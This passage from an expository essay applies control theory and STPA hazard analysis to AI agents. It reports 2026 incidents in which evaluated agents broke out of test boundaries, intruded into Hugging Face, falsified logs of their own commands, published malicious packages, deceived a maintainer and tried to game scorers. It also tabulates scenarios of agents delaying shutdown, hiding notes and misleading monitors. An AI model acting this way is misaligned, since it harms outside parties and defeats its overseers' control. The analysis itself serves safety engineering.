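| **Always 1%** | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |

In the first row, an example from Halpern and colleagues, the decision-maker knows that a better action exists and knows its exact reward, but the chance of finding it never exceeds one half. In the second row, the sum grows like the logarithm of the number of attempts, which is fast enough for learning in polynomial time. If it grows only like the logarithm of that logarithm, learning can take exponential time.

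This theory concerns a decision-maker's own actions, but a designer might apply it to a red team, a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. Suppose the team tries 100-token commands at random. The chance of success is the same on every attempt, so the sum of these chances grows without limit and the team will eventually find any harmful command. But if one command in 10^50 is harmful, finding one takes about 10^50 attempts.

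A skilled team does much better than random, but its search is more like searching for a proof. D is then the searcher's own estimate, and the condition depends on D's values in the distant future, so past attempts cannot show whether the sum converges. Even when the condition holds, the result guarantees a good average reward over a long run with high probability. That average can be good despite an early disaster, which a safety guarantee is supposed to rule out.

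Halpern and colleagues prove their impossibility result by constructing a process that agrees with everything the decision-maker knows but contains an extra action with the highest possible reward. A similar construction shows why a designer can't get a minimax bound over unlisted actions. For any controller, some possible world fits all the evidence but contains an unlisted action that does the greatest possible damage. The worst case over all such worlds is therefore the same for every controller.

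This argument applies unless the designer knows of a limit that also covers actions nobody has listed, such as the one set by the motor's 12-volt supply and windings. The operator can invent switching patterns that no engineer has imagined, but the limit still holds because it applies to the channel through which every pattern must act.

### When the process can act on the control loop

The proof that the controller's cost can't exceed V also assumes that the controller is fixed. In the broom example, the controller designed for γ = 2 has a gain of 3.10, and it needs a gain above 1 to keep the broom up. An opponent who can halve the gain twice can reduce it to 0.78. A lean of 0.01 then grows to 1 in about 20 time units even without a draught, so a bound on the draught's energy, strength or rate of change would not help.

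A process might also act on the sensor, as the tenant did with the lamp, or on its own permissions. In Pasqualetti and colleagues' model, the intruder could falsify readings, but only from a fixed set of sensors. An agent that finds an administrator's password can expand what it can alter during the game.

To represent this, the designer has to make the boundary between the players part of the state. The state is then no longer x alone but

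z = (x, h, k, A)

where h is the rule that turns the true state into a reading, k is the controller's rule, and A is the set of actions now open to the process. Each action can change all four. Suppose a clerk may open the key cupboard, one of the keys in it opens the manager's office, and the combination of the safe is on a note in the office. The clerk's official list has one entry, but in effect it includes opening the safe.

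If the designer knows all the rules by which permissions lead to further permissions, they can calculate the full set in simple cases by starting with the official list, adding everything it makes available, and repeating until nothing new appears. But in 1976, the computer scientists Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that no algorithm can decide, for every access-control system of a fairly general kind, whether a user could ever acquire a particular right. Algorithms do exist for more restricted systems, which is a good reason to use such a system. All these calculations assume that the software follows its stated rules, so they miss any permissions that can be gained through a programming error.

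### Three boundaries that failed in 2026

In July 2026, three organisations found that AI agents had gone outside the limits of cybersecurity tests. In each case the agents had to break into a target and retrieve a protected piece of data, and the testers had switched off some of the safeguards that released models have.

The largest case was an intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on it in August. The evaluation organisation METR examined the agents' behaviour separately in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The case prompted Anthropic to search its own records, which led to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described the third case in its *Incident Report*.

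| Tester | Assumed boundary | What the agents crossed | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | No contact with the internet or other agents, but access to a shared store of software packages | The store's access controls, then Hugging Face's production systems | About 1,200 agents in contact, about 700 in the attack |
| **Anthropic** | A simulated network without internet access | A live internet connection, then the systems of three real organisations | 6 of 141,006 runs |
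| **AISI** | Open internet access, for downloading tools | The intended use of that access, by targeting real people and organisations | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |

The proportions in the last column aren't comparable. Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, whereas AISI's runs all used a single hard challenge.

At OpenAI, unknown dynamics were the main problem, because the package store responded to some requests in ways that neither OpenAI nor the store's developer knew about. There was also an unintended channel from the start, because the permissions agents needed to install software also let them leave messages for other agents. Agents had been doing this since May. In late June, agents gained administrator control of the store. OpenAI took that copy offline on 5 July, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next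 day, agents had found a different way to leave messages and had begun using another unknown vulnerability to reach the internet. Blocking the known weaknesses had removed some of the agents' possible actions, but not the ones OpenAI didn't know about.

The agents then found exposed passwords and other credentials online, and between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' main message board. Sharing discoveries makes each agent much more likely to learn of unknown actions. If each independent attempt has one chance in 1,000 of revealing a new action, an agent that makes ten attempts alone has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. If 1,200 agents make ten attempts each and share the results, the chance that they all learn of the action is above 99.99 per cent.

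Some of the agents also interfered with the sensor by developing a way to make the record of a run show one command while the computer carried out another. METR found such substitutions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. All the ones it saw were small tests, though it couldn't rule out others that its classifiers had missed. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts. A designer who estimates an agent's behaviour from such records is using an h that the agent can change.

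Anthropic's case began with an unknown channel, internet access. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had none, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside company that ran the tests. In hypergame terms, the instructions described the same wrong game that the testers had in mind. The misperception was also stable, since the earliest incident dated from April and Anthropic discovered it only when it searched for such cases in July.

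In one run, a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, apparently treating the registry as part of the simulation. Over about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner installs new packages automatically. The effect of the upload depended on how this scanner worked, but the testers did not know about it and the model's written reasoning had never mentioned the company.

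AISI knew about its channel because it had opened the internet connection on purpose, but it hadn't anticipated how agents would use it. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs, though most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. No agent escaped from its isolated machine, so a designer who checked only that boundary would have concluded that the containment had worked.

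A similar case followed in October 2026, when the company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents a deliberately impossible task, to find official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and told them never to stop. About 40 agents started probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that owns the mathematics benchmark. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, the researchers then moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, but some agents recognised the substitution, found the real server's address and reconnected. Trajectory Labs said the model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

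In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports. The agent never ran the scripts. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection, but isn't certain.

### Did the agents have goals?

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. For most of each run, the models were following instructions in what they had been told was a simulation. But the three models behaved differently as evidence accumulated that the targets were real. The oldest continued its attack, another concluded that it was in a simulation after all, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled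 cases.

Misconfiguration explains less of AISI's case. Some prompts wrongly implied that the challenge had no solution within the rules, which may have encouraged agents to break them. But in other runs, an agent had the instructions it needed and still acted outside the intended scope. AISI regards the deception as a by-product of persistent work on the task.

According to METR, the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of them had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They soon worked out how to produce the secret answer for any task, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Many therefore kept working on ways to fake a legitimate solution, although OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained.

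This is evidence that the agents had goals in the same sense as the tenant. The agents saw no such check, so their stated reasoning strongly favored just submitting the answer. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody ran otherwise identical agents that knew there was no check. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, which looks like an aim beyond their own scores. But other agents had often recruited them by pointing out that they had no score left to lose.

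None of these accounts describes a wholly opposed player. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of METR's investigators, giving a personal view, called the attack a major warning shot. A reader replied that a system trying very hard to finish its task might fully explain it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell cites the same events as a significant loss of control.

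Whichever reading is right, a guarantee based on OpenAI's assumed boundary would have failed, because the agents took actions outside the admissible set. Motive does affect how soon an omission from the set matters. An agent may never try an omitted action it has no use for, but an agent trying to score well on an impossible task is likely to try every action it can find.

### Can an enclosure restore the list?

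A designer who can't predict what commands will do can instead limit which effects are possible. Suppose an AI agent manages the heating through a gate that accepts a whole number of degrees from 15 to 22 and discards everything else. The agent can still write 10^470 different messages, but the gate lets through only eight distinct settings, so the landlord can check them all.

In general, let E be the set of effects that the gate allows. If F(s) is in E for every sequence s, then

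max over s of J(u*, F(s)) ≤ max over e in E of J(u*, e)

The right-hand side doesn't require anyone to understand the token sequences or guess the agent's goals. It is the same kind of bound as the motor's 12 volts, and it answers the argument that unlisted actions rule out any guarantee. In related advice for robots, Halpern and colleagues say engineers should design the actions by hand if the chance of discovering useful ones is too low.

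The inequality holds only if several facts about the enclosure are true, and each of them needs checking:

- **The gate is the only way out.** Anthropic says that careful validation of all internet access paths before testing would have helped to reveal its problem sooner. Paths between agents matter too, because a limit on each agent separately doesn't cover what they can do together.
- **The gate enforces its list.** OpenAI's package store was supposed to reduce direct contact with the internet. It was also a complicated program with undiscovered faults, and it became the agents' main way out.
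- **The agent can't change the gate, its own permissions or the records.** This has to remain true for as long as the agent runs. A check at the start says nothing about permissions that the agent acquires later.
- **The designer knows what happens beyond the gate.** A permitted upload can set off an unknown company's scanner, and a permitted message can persuade a stranger.

Even a mathematical proof of these facts would depend on a model of the hardware and software, which might leave something out. But the designer now only has to check a simple gate with eight permitted values, which is ordinary engineering and a much smaller task than predicting the effects of every command an agent could write.

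Limiting an agent's network access also limits what it can be used for. OpenAI's agents needed software packages for their work, and AISI wanted to measure what a capable attacker with internet access could do. AISI now plans to require its testers to justify internet access each time, add finer network controls, and monitor runs as they happen. It says that good containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries.

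Some jobs can't be done through a narrow interface. If an agent's job is to write to people, its permitted effects include whatever a reader might do after reading any message it could write. Allowing only email closes the other channels, but the designer still faces 10^470 possible messages and has no specification of how the reader will respond to them.

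## Have these methods been tried on language models?

Since 2024, researchers have adapted safe sets, barrier functions and safety filters to language models. In nearly all of this work, the controller is the model or a filter attached to it, and the opponent, if there is one, is the user or the environment.

### A game between a chatbot and its user

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) describe a conversation as a game. Its joint state contains the state of the world, the AI's internal state, and the human's beliefs and intentions. Neither player can see all of this, so the AI has to calculate with its own internal state, z, which for a chatbot might be an encoding of the conversation so far.

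The failure set contains the states in which a critical human need goes unmet, for example because someone is injured or financially ruined. A chatbot often can't observe such failures directly, so Bajcsy and Fisac replace the true failure set with an inferred one, which contains the internal states in which the AI judges that a failure may have occurred. The AI's criteria for failure can come from designers' rules, common sense, a user's feedback, or inferences from the user's behaviour.

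In the notation of the broom example, u is the controller's action, here the AI's next message, and w is the opponent's action, here the human's response. The margin ℓ(z) is negative in the inferred failure set. The safety value is then

V(z) = max over u, min over w of min{ ℓ(z), E[V(f(z, u, w, o))] }

where o is whatever else the AI observes, f gives its next internal state, and E is the average over possible observations. The AI tries to keep the smallest future margin as large as possible, and the imagined human tries to make it as small as possible. The maximum comes first because the human reads the message before responding.

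This value defines a safety filter. Let Q(z, u) be the worst result after message u, which is the part of the formula to the right of "max over u". If Q is positive, the filter lets the message through. Otherwise it replaces the message with one from a fallback policy that aims only at safety.

In Bajcsy and Fisac's example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot could say "take a bowl", which is harmless at that moment, but the child might choose a metal bowl and later put it in the microwave. Suppose the smallest margin is 1 with a china bowl and −1 with a metal one.

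| Chatbot's message | Child takes china | Child takes metal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Take a bowl"** | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **"Take a microwave-safe bowl"** | 1 | Assumed not to happen | 1 |

The filter replaces the first message with the second. A filter that checked only whether the current message was harmful would have let the first through.

The second message is safe only because the designer assumes that the child will understand and follow it. Bajcsy and Fisac use the term "predictive action bound" for the set of responses that the AI has to allow for, which serves as the admissible set. If the bound includes a child who ignores the instruction, the second message also has a worst case of −1. If the bound is wide enough, no message is safe, because a child could microwave a metal bowl without asking anyone.

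Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if the monitor correctly rates the fallback policy as safe at the start, the filtered system never enters the inferred failure set, whatever messages the AI proposes and however the human behaves within the bound. But their formula averages over observations, so a positive value doesn't rule out failure. Suppose nine observations in ten lead to a state worth 3 and the tenth to a state worth −2. The average is 2.5, so the message passes, even though one time in ten the human could then force a failure.

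Bajcsy and Fisac's paper contains no trained filter. They expect that, for the foreseeable future, learned filters will provide statistical assurances, which would still allow rare disasters.

### From refusal to recovery

*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), by Pandya, Bland and colleagues including Fisac and Bajcsy, presents such a filter for AI agents, called ReGuard. Most guardrails for language models block an output that looks dangerous and do nothing else. This isn't always safe, since a car travelling towards an obstacle will hit it if the driving software refuses to answer. ReGuard therefore learns both when to intervene and what to do instead.

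It represents the state as text. In a driving task, the text describes the car's position and heading and the distances to obstacles and road edges. In a shopping task, the text is a version of the web page, about 500 to 900 tokens long. A small open model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, encodes this text. The failure margin comes from the simulated outcome, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the budget minus the cart total.

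Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned the model by reinforcement learning so that its score for each possible token became an estimate of Q. The basic training rule is

Q(z, u) = (1 − γ)ℓ + γ min{ ℓ, max over u′ of Q(z′, u′) }

Here z′, u′ and ℓ are the state, action and margin at the next step, and γ is a discount factor of 0.99, not the attenuation level. If the next margin is 5 but the best that can follow is −1, Q is 0.05 − 0.99 = −0.94, so the action counts as unsafe.

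The discount helps training converge, but it can hide distant failures. If the margin stays at 5 and then drops unavoidably to −1 at the twentieth step, Q starts slightly above zero. This problem can't arise in the shopping task because the agent has only five moves.

The rule has no minimum over w. ReGuard looks for the best that the AI can do in its environment, without an opponent.

In the driving test, a car moved at constant speed past two fixed obstacles, and a model chose whether to steer left, right or straight ahead. The table compares ReGuard, driving by itself, with several alternatives. Two of them learned from scores for single actions, which came from a language model's judgment of whether the action was safe in one case and from a filter that knew the car's exact state in the other.

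| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter with the exact state** | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| **Trained on that filter's answers** | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| **ReGuard** | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| **Trained on a model's opinions** | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| **GPT-5 with minimal reasoning** | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| **GPT-4o** | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Training on real consequences worked much better than training on another model's assessment of them. But when ReGuard allowed an action that its own recovery policy would fail to recover from, its monitor warned only 56 per cent of the time. Pandya and colleagues say ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover.

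They then attached the same guardrail, without retraining it, to three Llama models of increasing size, and it had the highest success rate with each. They compared it with a version of LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, that they had trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it could stop the simulation when it predicted a crash. Giving it a recovery policy barely helped, because it predicted crashes too late for the car to recover.

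The shopping task is the closest of these tests to ordinary tool use. An agent had to bring a cart below $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The small model ReGuard was built from succeeded with five. A difference of two carts is weak evidence of improvement, but the task shows the value of planning ahead, since an agent that removes cheap items first may use up its five removals before the total falls below $50.

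In the third task, the AI could only advise a simulated driver, another language model. Pandya and colleagues supplied ReGuard with the correct steering action, so the task tested whether it could persuade the driver. With ReGuard speaking only when the driver's intended action looked unsafe, the success rate rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. With a driver that followed only urgent advice, it rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent, and ReGuard learned to stress the danger and put its instructions in capitals. ReGuard intervened at 62 per cent of steps with the first driver and 72 per cent with the second.

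Pandya and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee. Their method needs a simulator that reports harmful outcomes reliably, and many tasks for AI agents don't have one. Each guardrail also covers only failures that fit the definition it was trained on.

### Filters inside the model

Other filters use a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes before choosing each token. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, treat the sequence of hidden states as a process that changes over time. They count text as a failure if a separate classifier gives it a probability of at least one half of being offensive. They train a network to predict from the current hidden state whether the text will later become offensive.

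Of the monitor's two versions, the one that caught more offensive completions on Llama2-7b flagged 98.5 per cent of them and passed 75 per cent of the harmless ones. If 100 of every 1,000 completions were offensive, it would flag about 98 of those and 225 harmless ones, so about 70 per cent of its alarms would be false. It usually gave its first warning within about a dozen tokens.

The filter can also act on a warning by trying random small changes to the hidden state and keeping the one with the best predicted value. Among prompts that had produced offensive text, this made 54 to 85 per cent of completions inoffensive, depending on the model, but the completions also became less relevant to their prompts.

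Karnik and Bansal describe the value as a worst case, but they calculate it for a model that always picks its most likely next token. The value therefore covers only the single path the model follows when no opponent interferes. They leave tests against adaptive attackers to future work.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, did test one. They trained a barrier function b on hidden states from safe and unsafe responses, so that b is positive for the safe ones. When b falls below zero, the filter makes the smallest change to the hidden state's movement, v, that satisfies

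∇b·v ≥ −αb

If b is −1 and α is 0.1, for example, the movement has to raise b at a rate of at least 0.1 per step. The correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 191 for the closest earlier method.

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The first pair of columns averages the results of nine attack methods that Tran and colleagues also used in training, though with different harmful requests. The second pair covers an adaptive attack that they left out of training and optimised against the defended model.

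| Model | Nine attacks, undefended | Nine attacks, defended | Adaptive attack, undefended | Adaptive attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-2-9B** | 19.5 | 0.0 | 70 | 53.0 |
| **Ministral-8B** | 51.2 | 0.8 | 74 | 19.6 |
| **Llama2-7B** | 6.1 | 1.3 | 72 | 1.6 |
| **Qwen2-1.5B** | 23.9 | 0.7 | 62 | 24.8 |

As in the Go experiments, the defence that stopped every familiar attack on Gemma failed more than half the time against an attack designed to beat it.

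A stronger correction reduces the adaptive attack's success rate but makes the model less useful. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 0.3 cut the success rate from 24.8 to 1.3 per cent, but it also raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 29 to 70 per cent and lowered a general-knowledge score from 55.7 to 43.6. Even at 0.01, the setting in the table, this model's score on a mathematics test fell from 24.9 to 13.0, although the other three models lost less than two points.

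Tran and colleagues prove that the correction moves the hidden state towards the learned safe set if a simple local description of how the state moves is accurate. They don't prove that the resulting text is safe, and the adaptive attack probably exploits that gap.

### A user who plans several messages ahead

In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker approaches a harmful request gradually. The attacker might ask first about heist films, then about their plots, and then for a plan for a robbery. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, put this attacker into the equation. The state x summarises the dialogue so far, w is the user's next message, and r(x, w) is high when the reply is likely to be unsafe. Their barrier function is

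φ(x) = max over w in W of r(x, w) + η

where W is the set of reasonable next messages and η is an extra margin. If φ is negative, no message in W should produce an unsafe reply. Their theorem also requires that every message in W leads to another state with this property, so the attacker can't make progress by being patient.

Nobody can list W or search all of it. Hu and colleagues therefore train on the assumption that each message in their collection of attacks was the most dangerous one available at that point. According to *TRACE* (2026), which uses the released filter as a baseline, the collection contained about 4,000 dialogues from four attack methods used against GPT-3.5-turbo. The worst collected message may be less dangerous than the worst admissible one, just as a trained opponent may be weaker than the worst admissible opponent. For example, if the worst collected message gives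 r = −0.2, the dialogue counts as safe when η is 0.1, but an attacker may later find a message that gives r = 0.3.

### What if the model is the opponent?

The table shows who occupies each role in the calculations behind these methods.

| Work | Controller | Opponent in the calculation | Source of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bajcsy and Fisac** | The AI | Human, within a bound | The AI's internal state |
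| **Pandya and colleagues** | Guardrail on an agent | None | Text, encoded by the guardrail |
| **Karnik and Bansal** | Filter inside the model | None | The model's hidden states |
| **Tran and colleagues** | Filter inside the model | None | The model's hidden states |
| **Hu and colleagues** | Filter on user messages | User, choosing from W | Separate model of the dialogue |

The AI is not the opponent in any of these calculations. Even in the jailbreak tests, the attackers are outsiders who try to make the model misbehave.

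To treat the model as the opponent, a designer would let w be the model's action and u the action of an outside controller, which might refuse a request or withdraw a permission. A controller that reviews each action before it takes effect has the advantage of seeing w before choosing u. But it still needs a safe response, and as the driving example showed, refusing isn't always safe. The minimum now runs over everything the model can do, including commands whose effects nobody knows.

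The source of the state becomes a bigger problem when the AI has goals of its own. In the human-AI game, the AI supplies its internal state, its estimate of whether a failure has occurred, and its prediction of what the human may do. If the AI never represents anything as a failure, the inferred failure set is empty, so V is positive everywhere and the filter never intervenes. The theorem still holds, because the system never enters an empty set, but it doesn't protect anyone from actual failures.

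Hidden-state filters are less exposed to this, because people or separate classifiers label the failures. But they still take their readings from the model they are supposed to control, so the model may be able to affect those readings, like an intruder tampering with a sensor. No experiment here tests whether a model can deliberately make its hidden states look safe. The adaptive attack shows that someone who controls only the prompt can often get harmful text past such a filter, so the readings are unreliable even when the model isn't trying to evade it.

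The same problem arises in robotics without any deception. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes filters for failures that are hard to write as equations, such as a robot spilling the contents of a bag. The filters rely on a learned world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. *When World Models Lie* (2026) considers what happens when that network is wrong. The failure margin and the safety value both depend on the network's representation of the world, so one mistake can corrupt both. A second learned value based on the same representation might repeat the error.

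Bajcsy and Fisac argue that safety assurances will improve as AI models become more capable, because the models will make better predictions. This is plausible when the model is on the controller's side, but if it is the opponent, it may also get better at finding gaps in the filter. They also require a filter that no unauthorised party can remove or alter, but some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had already learned to falsify the records of their own commands.

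In the shopping task, a designer could avoid part of the problem with an outside limit like the prepaid card's, such as a payment system that declines any order above $50. ReGuard would still be useful because it could help the agent complete an order within the limit instead of having its payment declined.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a more general way to separate the safety check from the AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has three parts:

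- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

In control terms, the world model is a process model and the specification defines the failure set. The case for the framework is that a proof can cover every situation in the world model, while tests cover only some. Like other worst-case guarantees, the proof wouldn't depend on the AI's goals, so it could hold even for an AI that behaves well only when tested.

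The proof is only as reliable as the world model, and no current model fully describes the possible consequences of an agent's emails. The specification is also difficult to write, since "don't harm the child" is harder to formalise than "keep the cart below $50". Even with an adequate world model and specification, proving a useful property of a large neural network may be impractical.

Supporters of the approach reply that the verifier doesn't have to analyse the whole network. An AI could propose a plan or a simpler controller together with a proof, and a small, trusted program could check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one. The world model can also include several possible effects when the true one is uncertain, and AI could help people write it. These replies are strongest for the third objection. But the model still has to include the effect that matters, and if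 it includes too many, the verifier may reject every useful plan.

In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop this approach. It focuses on AI for particular domains, where engineers already have models of the process. An electricity grid, for example, has known equations and limits on voltage and current. There are no such equations or limits for the behaviour of the child with the bowl, so a proof about the chatbot's advice would have to start from an assumption about what the child will do.

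## What does a hierarchical control model gain from a game inside it?

Safety engineers often work on systems that nobody can fully describe with equations, such as hospitals or airlines. STAMP, Leveson's model of layered controllers, comes with a method for finding hazards in such systems, called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). STPA uses diagrams and structured questions instead of equations, and its basic form doesn't cover any goals the controlled process may have. Several recent studies have applied STPA to AI agents, whose goals may matter a great deal.

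### How STPA finds hazards

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the method into four steps. Ontario's water supply can serve as an example.

- **Purpose.** Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as people falling ill, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as water with too little chlorine in the mains.
- **Control structure.** They draw the controllers, the control actions and the feedback. Here the utility adds chlorine and measures how much remains.
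- **Unsafe control actions.** For each control action, they ask whether it could lead to a hazard if the controller leaves it out, takes it, takes it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for the wrong length of time.
- **Loss scenarios.** They work out how each of these could happen. For example, the utility might stop adding chlorine too soon because a meter reads too high.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the last step that sorts loss scenarios into four classes. In the first two, the controller chooses badly, either despite correct feedback or because its feedback is wrong or late. In the third, it chooses well but the command never reaches the process. In the fourth, it chooses well and the command arrives, but the process responds unexpectedly. A process with its own goals fits most naturally into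 the fourth class, alongside disturbances and dynamics that the model leaves out.

In STPA, a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the system's environment. Water with too little chlorine is a hazard even while the wells are clean, because bacteria may get in later. The unsafe states in the broom example are similar, but the engineer could calculate where they begin, while STPA analysts have to judge the worst case themselves.

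The worst case in this definition also covers only the environment. The controlled process is part of the system, so an analyst who follows the definition considers the worst possible weather but not the worst an employee could do. The analyst considers the employee only at the later steps, if at all.

### Vulnerabilities without motives

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, apply the same approach to deliberate attacks. They focus on the structure that allowed the system to enter a vulnerable state rather than on the attacker. If a museum has a skylight that doesn't close and a side door with a weak lock, an analyst can list both as vulnerabilities without knowing whether any burglar is interested.

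The main argument for this choice is that an analyst rarely knows who will attack or why. A repair that makes a weakness unusable works against every attacker, just as a worst-case guarantee holds whatever goals the process has. The repair may also prevent accidents, as when a mended skylight keeps out rain. *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Leveson, 2020) likewise calls for methods that analyse safety and security together, and for a view of security that goes beyond keeping intruders out.

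Suppose a museum can afford to repair either its skylight or its door, but not both. Repairing the skylight stops the rain damage, because the rain won't come in through the door instead. But it may not prevent a single theft, because a burglar who can use either entrance will try the door. To choose between the repairs, the museum has to predict how the burglar will respond, which requires at least a rough model of the burglar.

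*SAFE and Secure* makes the opposite choice from Young and Leveson. Its hazard analysis combines an adversary model from computer security with the usual categories of faults, so that analysts can examine an error's immediate effect separately from its cause. Netkachova and Bloomfield write in *Security informed safety* that attackers are becoming more sophisticated while simple attacks are becoming a commodity, which is a reason to keep such a model up to date.

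It makes sense to list vulnerabilities before modeling the adversary, because an analyst who starts with known attackers may overlook a weakness that none of them has used. The adversary model can then help decide which vulnerabilities to fix.

### An AI model in the controlled process

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, list four ways an AI inside a controlled process might not carry out a control action. For instance, an AI that runs a building's heating might not turn off the boiler when the landlord orders it to.

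- The AI refuses because it has seen a forecast of frost, and the landlord wouldn't want the pipes to burst.
- Its designers gave it only some of the landlord's aims, such as warm rooms, so it ignores orders that serve the others.
- It has all the right aims but ranks them differently, putting warmth above fuel costs.
- It has a separate goal, such as an unbroken operating record, and obeys only when an order doesn't interfere with it.

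The boiler stays on in all four cases, so the landlord can't tell them apart by looking at it. But overriding the AI would burst the pipes in the first case and give the landlord what he wanted in the other three. The first AI resembles the conscientious builder who refused to remove a supporting wall.

Barrett and colleagues also allow for an AI that has its own model of the controller, possibly without the controller's knowledge. They list misaligned goals among the causes of lost control, but their scope excludes how to align an AI, hostile people, hostile AI agents in other systems, and interactions among several agents inside the process. Their framework would therefore not cover much of the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents cooperated.

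*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses an AI research agent that a company uses internally without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy. Its 18 hazards include the agent sending sensitive data outside the company. Some of the resulting scenarios have little to do with the agent's goals. In one, staff detect attempted data theft but delay the shutdown because they are under pressure to finish important research. In another, the agent persuades a human auditor to pass code that the auditor would otherwise have found suspicious.

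Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent at a generic AI developer, which they reconstructed from public documents. Their control structure has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer, and the agent itself. The agent takes instructions from the engineer and acts on the company's code, so it is both a controller and a controlled process. With the help of a language model, they produced about 250 loss scenarios and merged them into 35 general types.

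The hierarchy also helped Carlucci and colleagues find problems that a game between one controller and one opponent would leave out. The public documents named somebody who could authorise temporary deployment of a model before a full audit, but nobody who could pause or restrict its use afterwards. They point out that such a person may exist even if the developer hasn't said so. Nobody has yet checked any of their findings against a developer's operational data.

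### Five entries in the box

Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which assumes that variations come from people and systems doing their best. They say that an agent that adapted its behaviour to avoid monitoring would violate this assumption. STPA doesn't make this assumption, but its diagram has no standard place to record what the controlled process knows or wants. An analyst could add five entries to the box for that process. The table fills them in for the coding agent, using the generic developer's arrangements where they are known.

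| Entry | Coding agent |
|---|---|
| **Action set** | Writing code and running commands, plus anything these make possible |
| **Information** | Its task, the company's code, and the code and documentation of its own safeguards |
| **Objective** | Its assigned task, and possibly other goals |
| **Model of the controller** | Unknown, but could include what monitors flag and when people look |
| **Speed** | Possibly hundreds of actions before a person sees the record |

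The first three entries correspond to the action set, information pattern and payoff of a differential game. Speed would be part of the game's dynamics. The agent's model of the controller needs its own entry because it may be wrong. In the Hugging Face attack, many agents kept trying to fake legitimate solutions because they wrongly believed the scorer would check for them. An analyst who recorded only what the scorer really did would not have predicted this behaviour.

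Most scenarios that seem to require a scheming agent can also happen by accident. The next table pairs the two versions of each, using scenarios from Mylius and from Carlucci and colleagues, with some details added for illustration.

| Loss scenario | Without goals | With goals |
|---|---|---|
| **The process doesn't stop when told** | The program has frozen | The agent puts off stopping until its task is done |
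| **Work continues after shutdown** | A forgotten background program keeps running | The agent starts one so that its task can continue |
| **Feedback is false** | The logging software has a fault | The agent writes a record that will satisfy the monitor |
| **A reviewer accepts bad code** | The explanation attached to the code sets the reviewer's expectations | The agent words the explanation to get the code accepted |
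| **Information survives a memory reset** | The reset has a bug | The agent hides notes in files that it may edit |
| **The process gets round a restriction** | No equivalent | The agent looks for another route to the same result |
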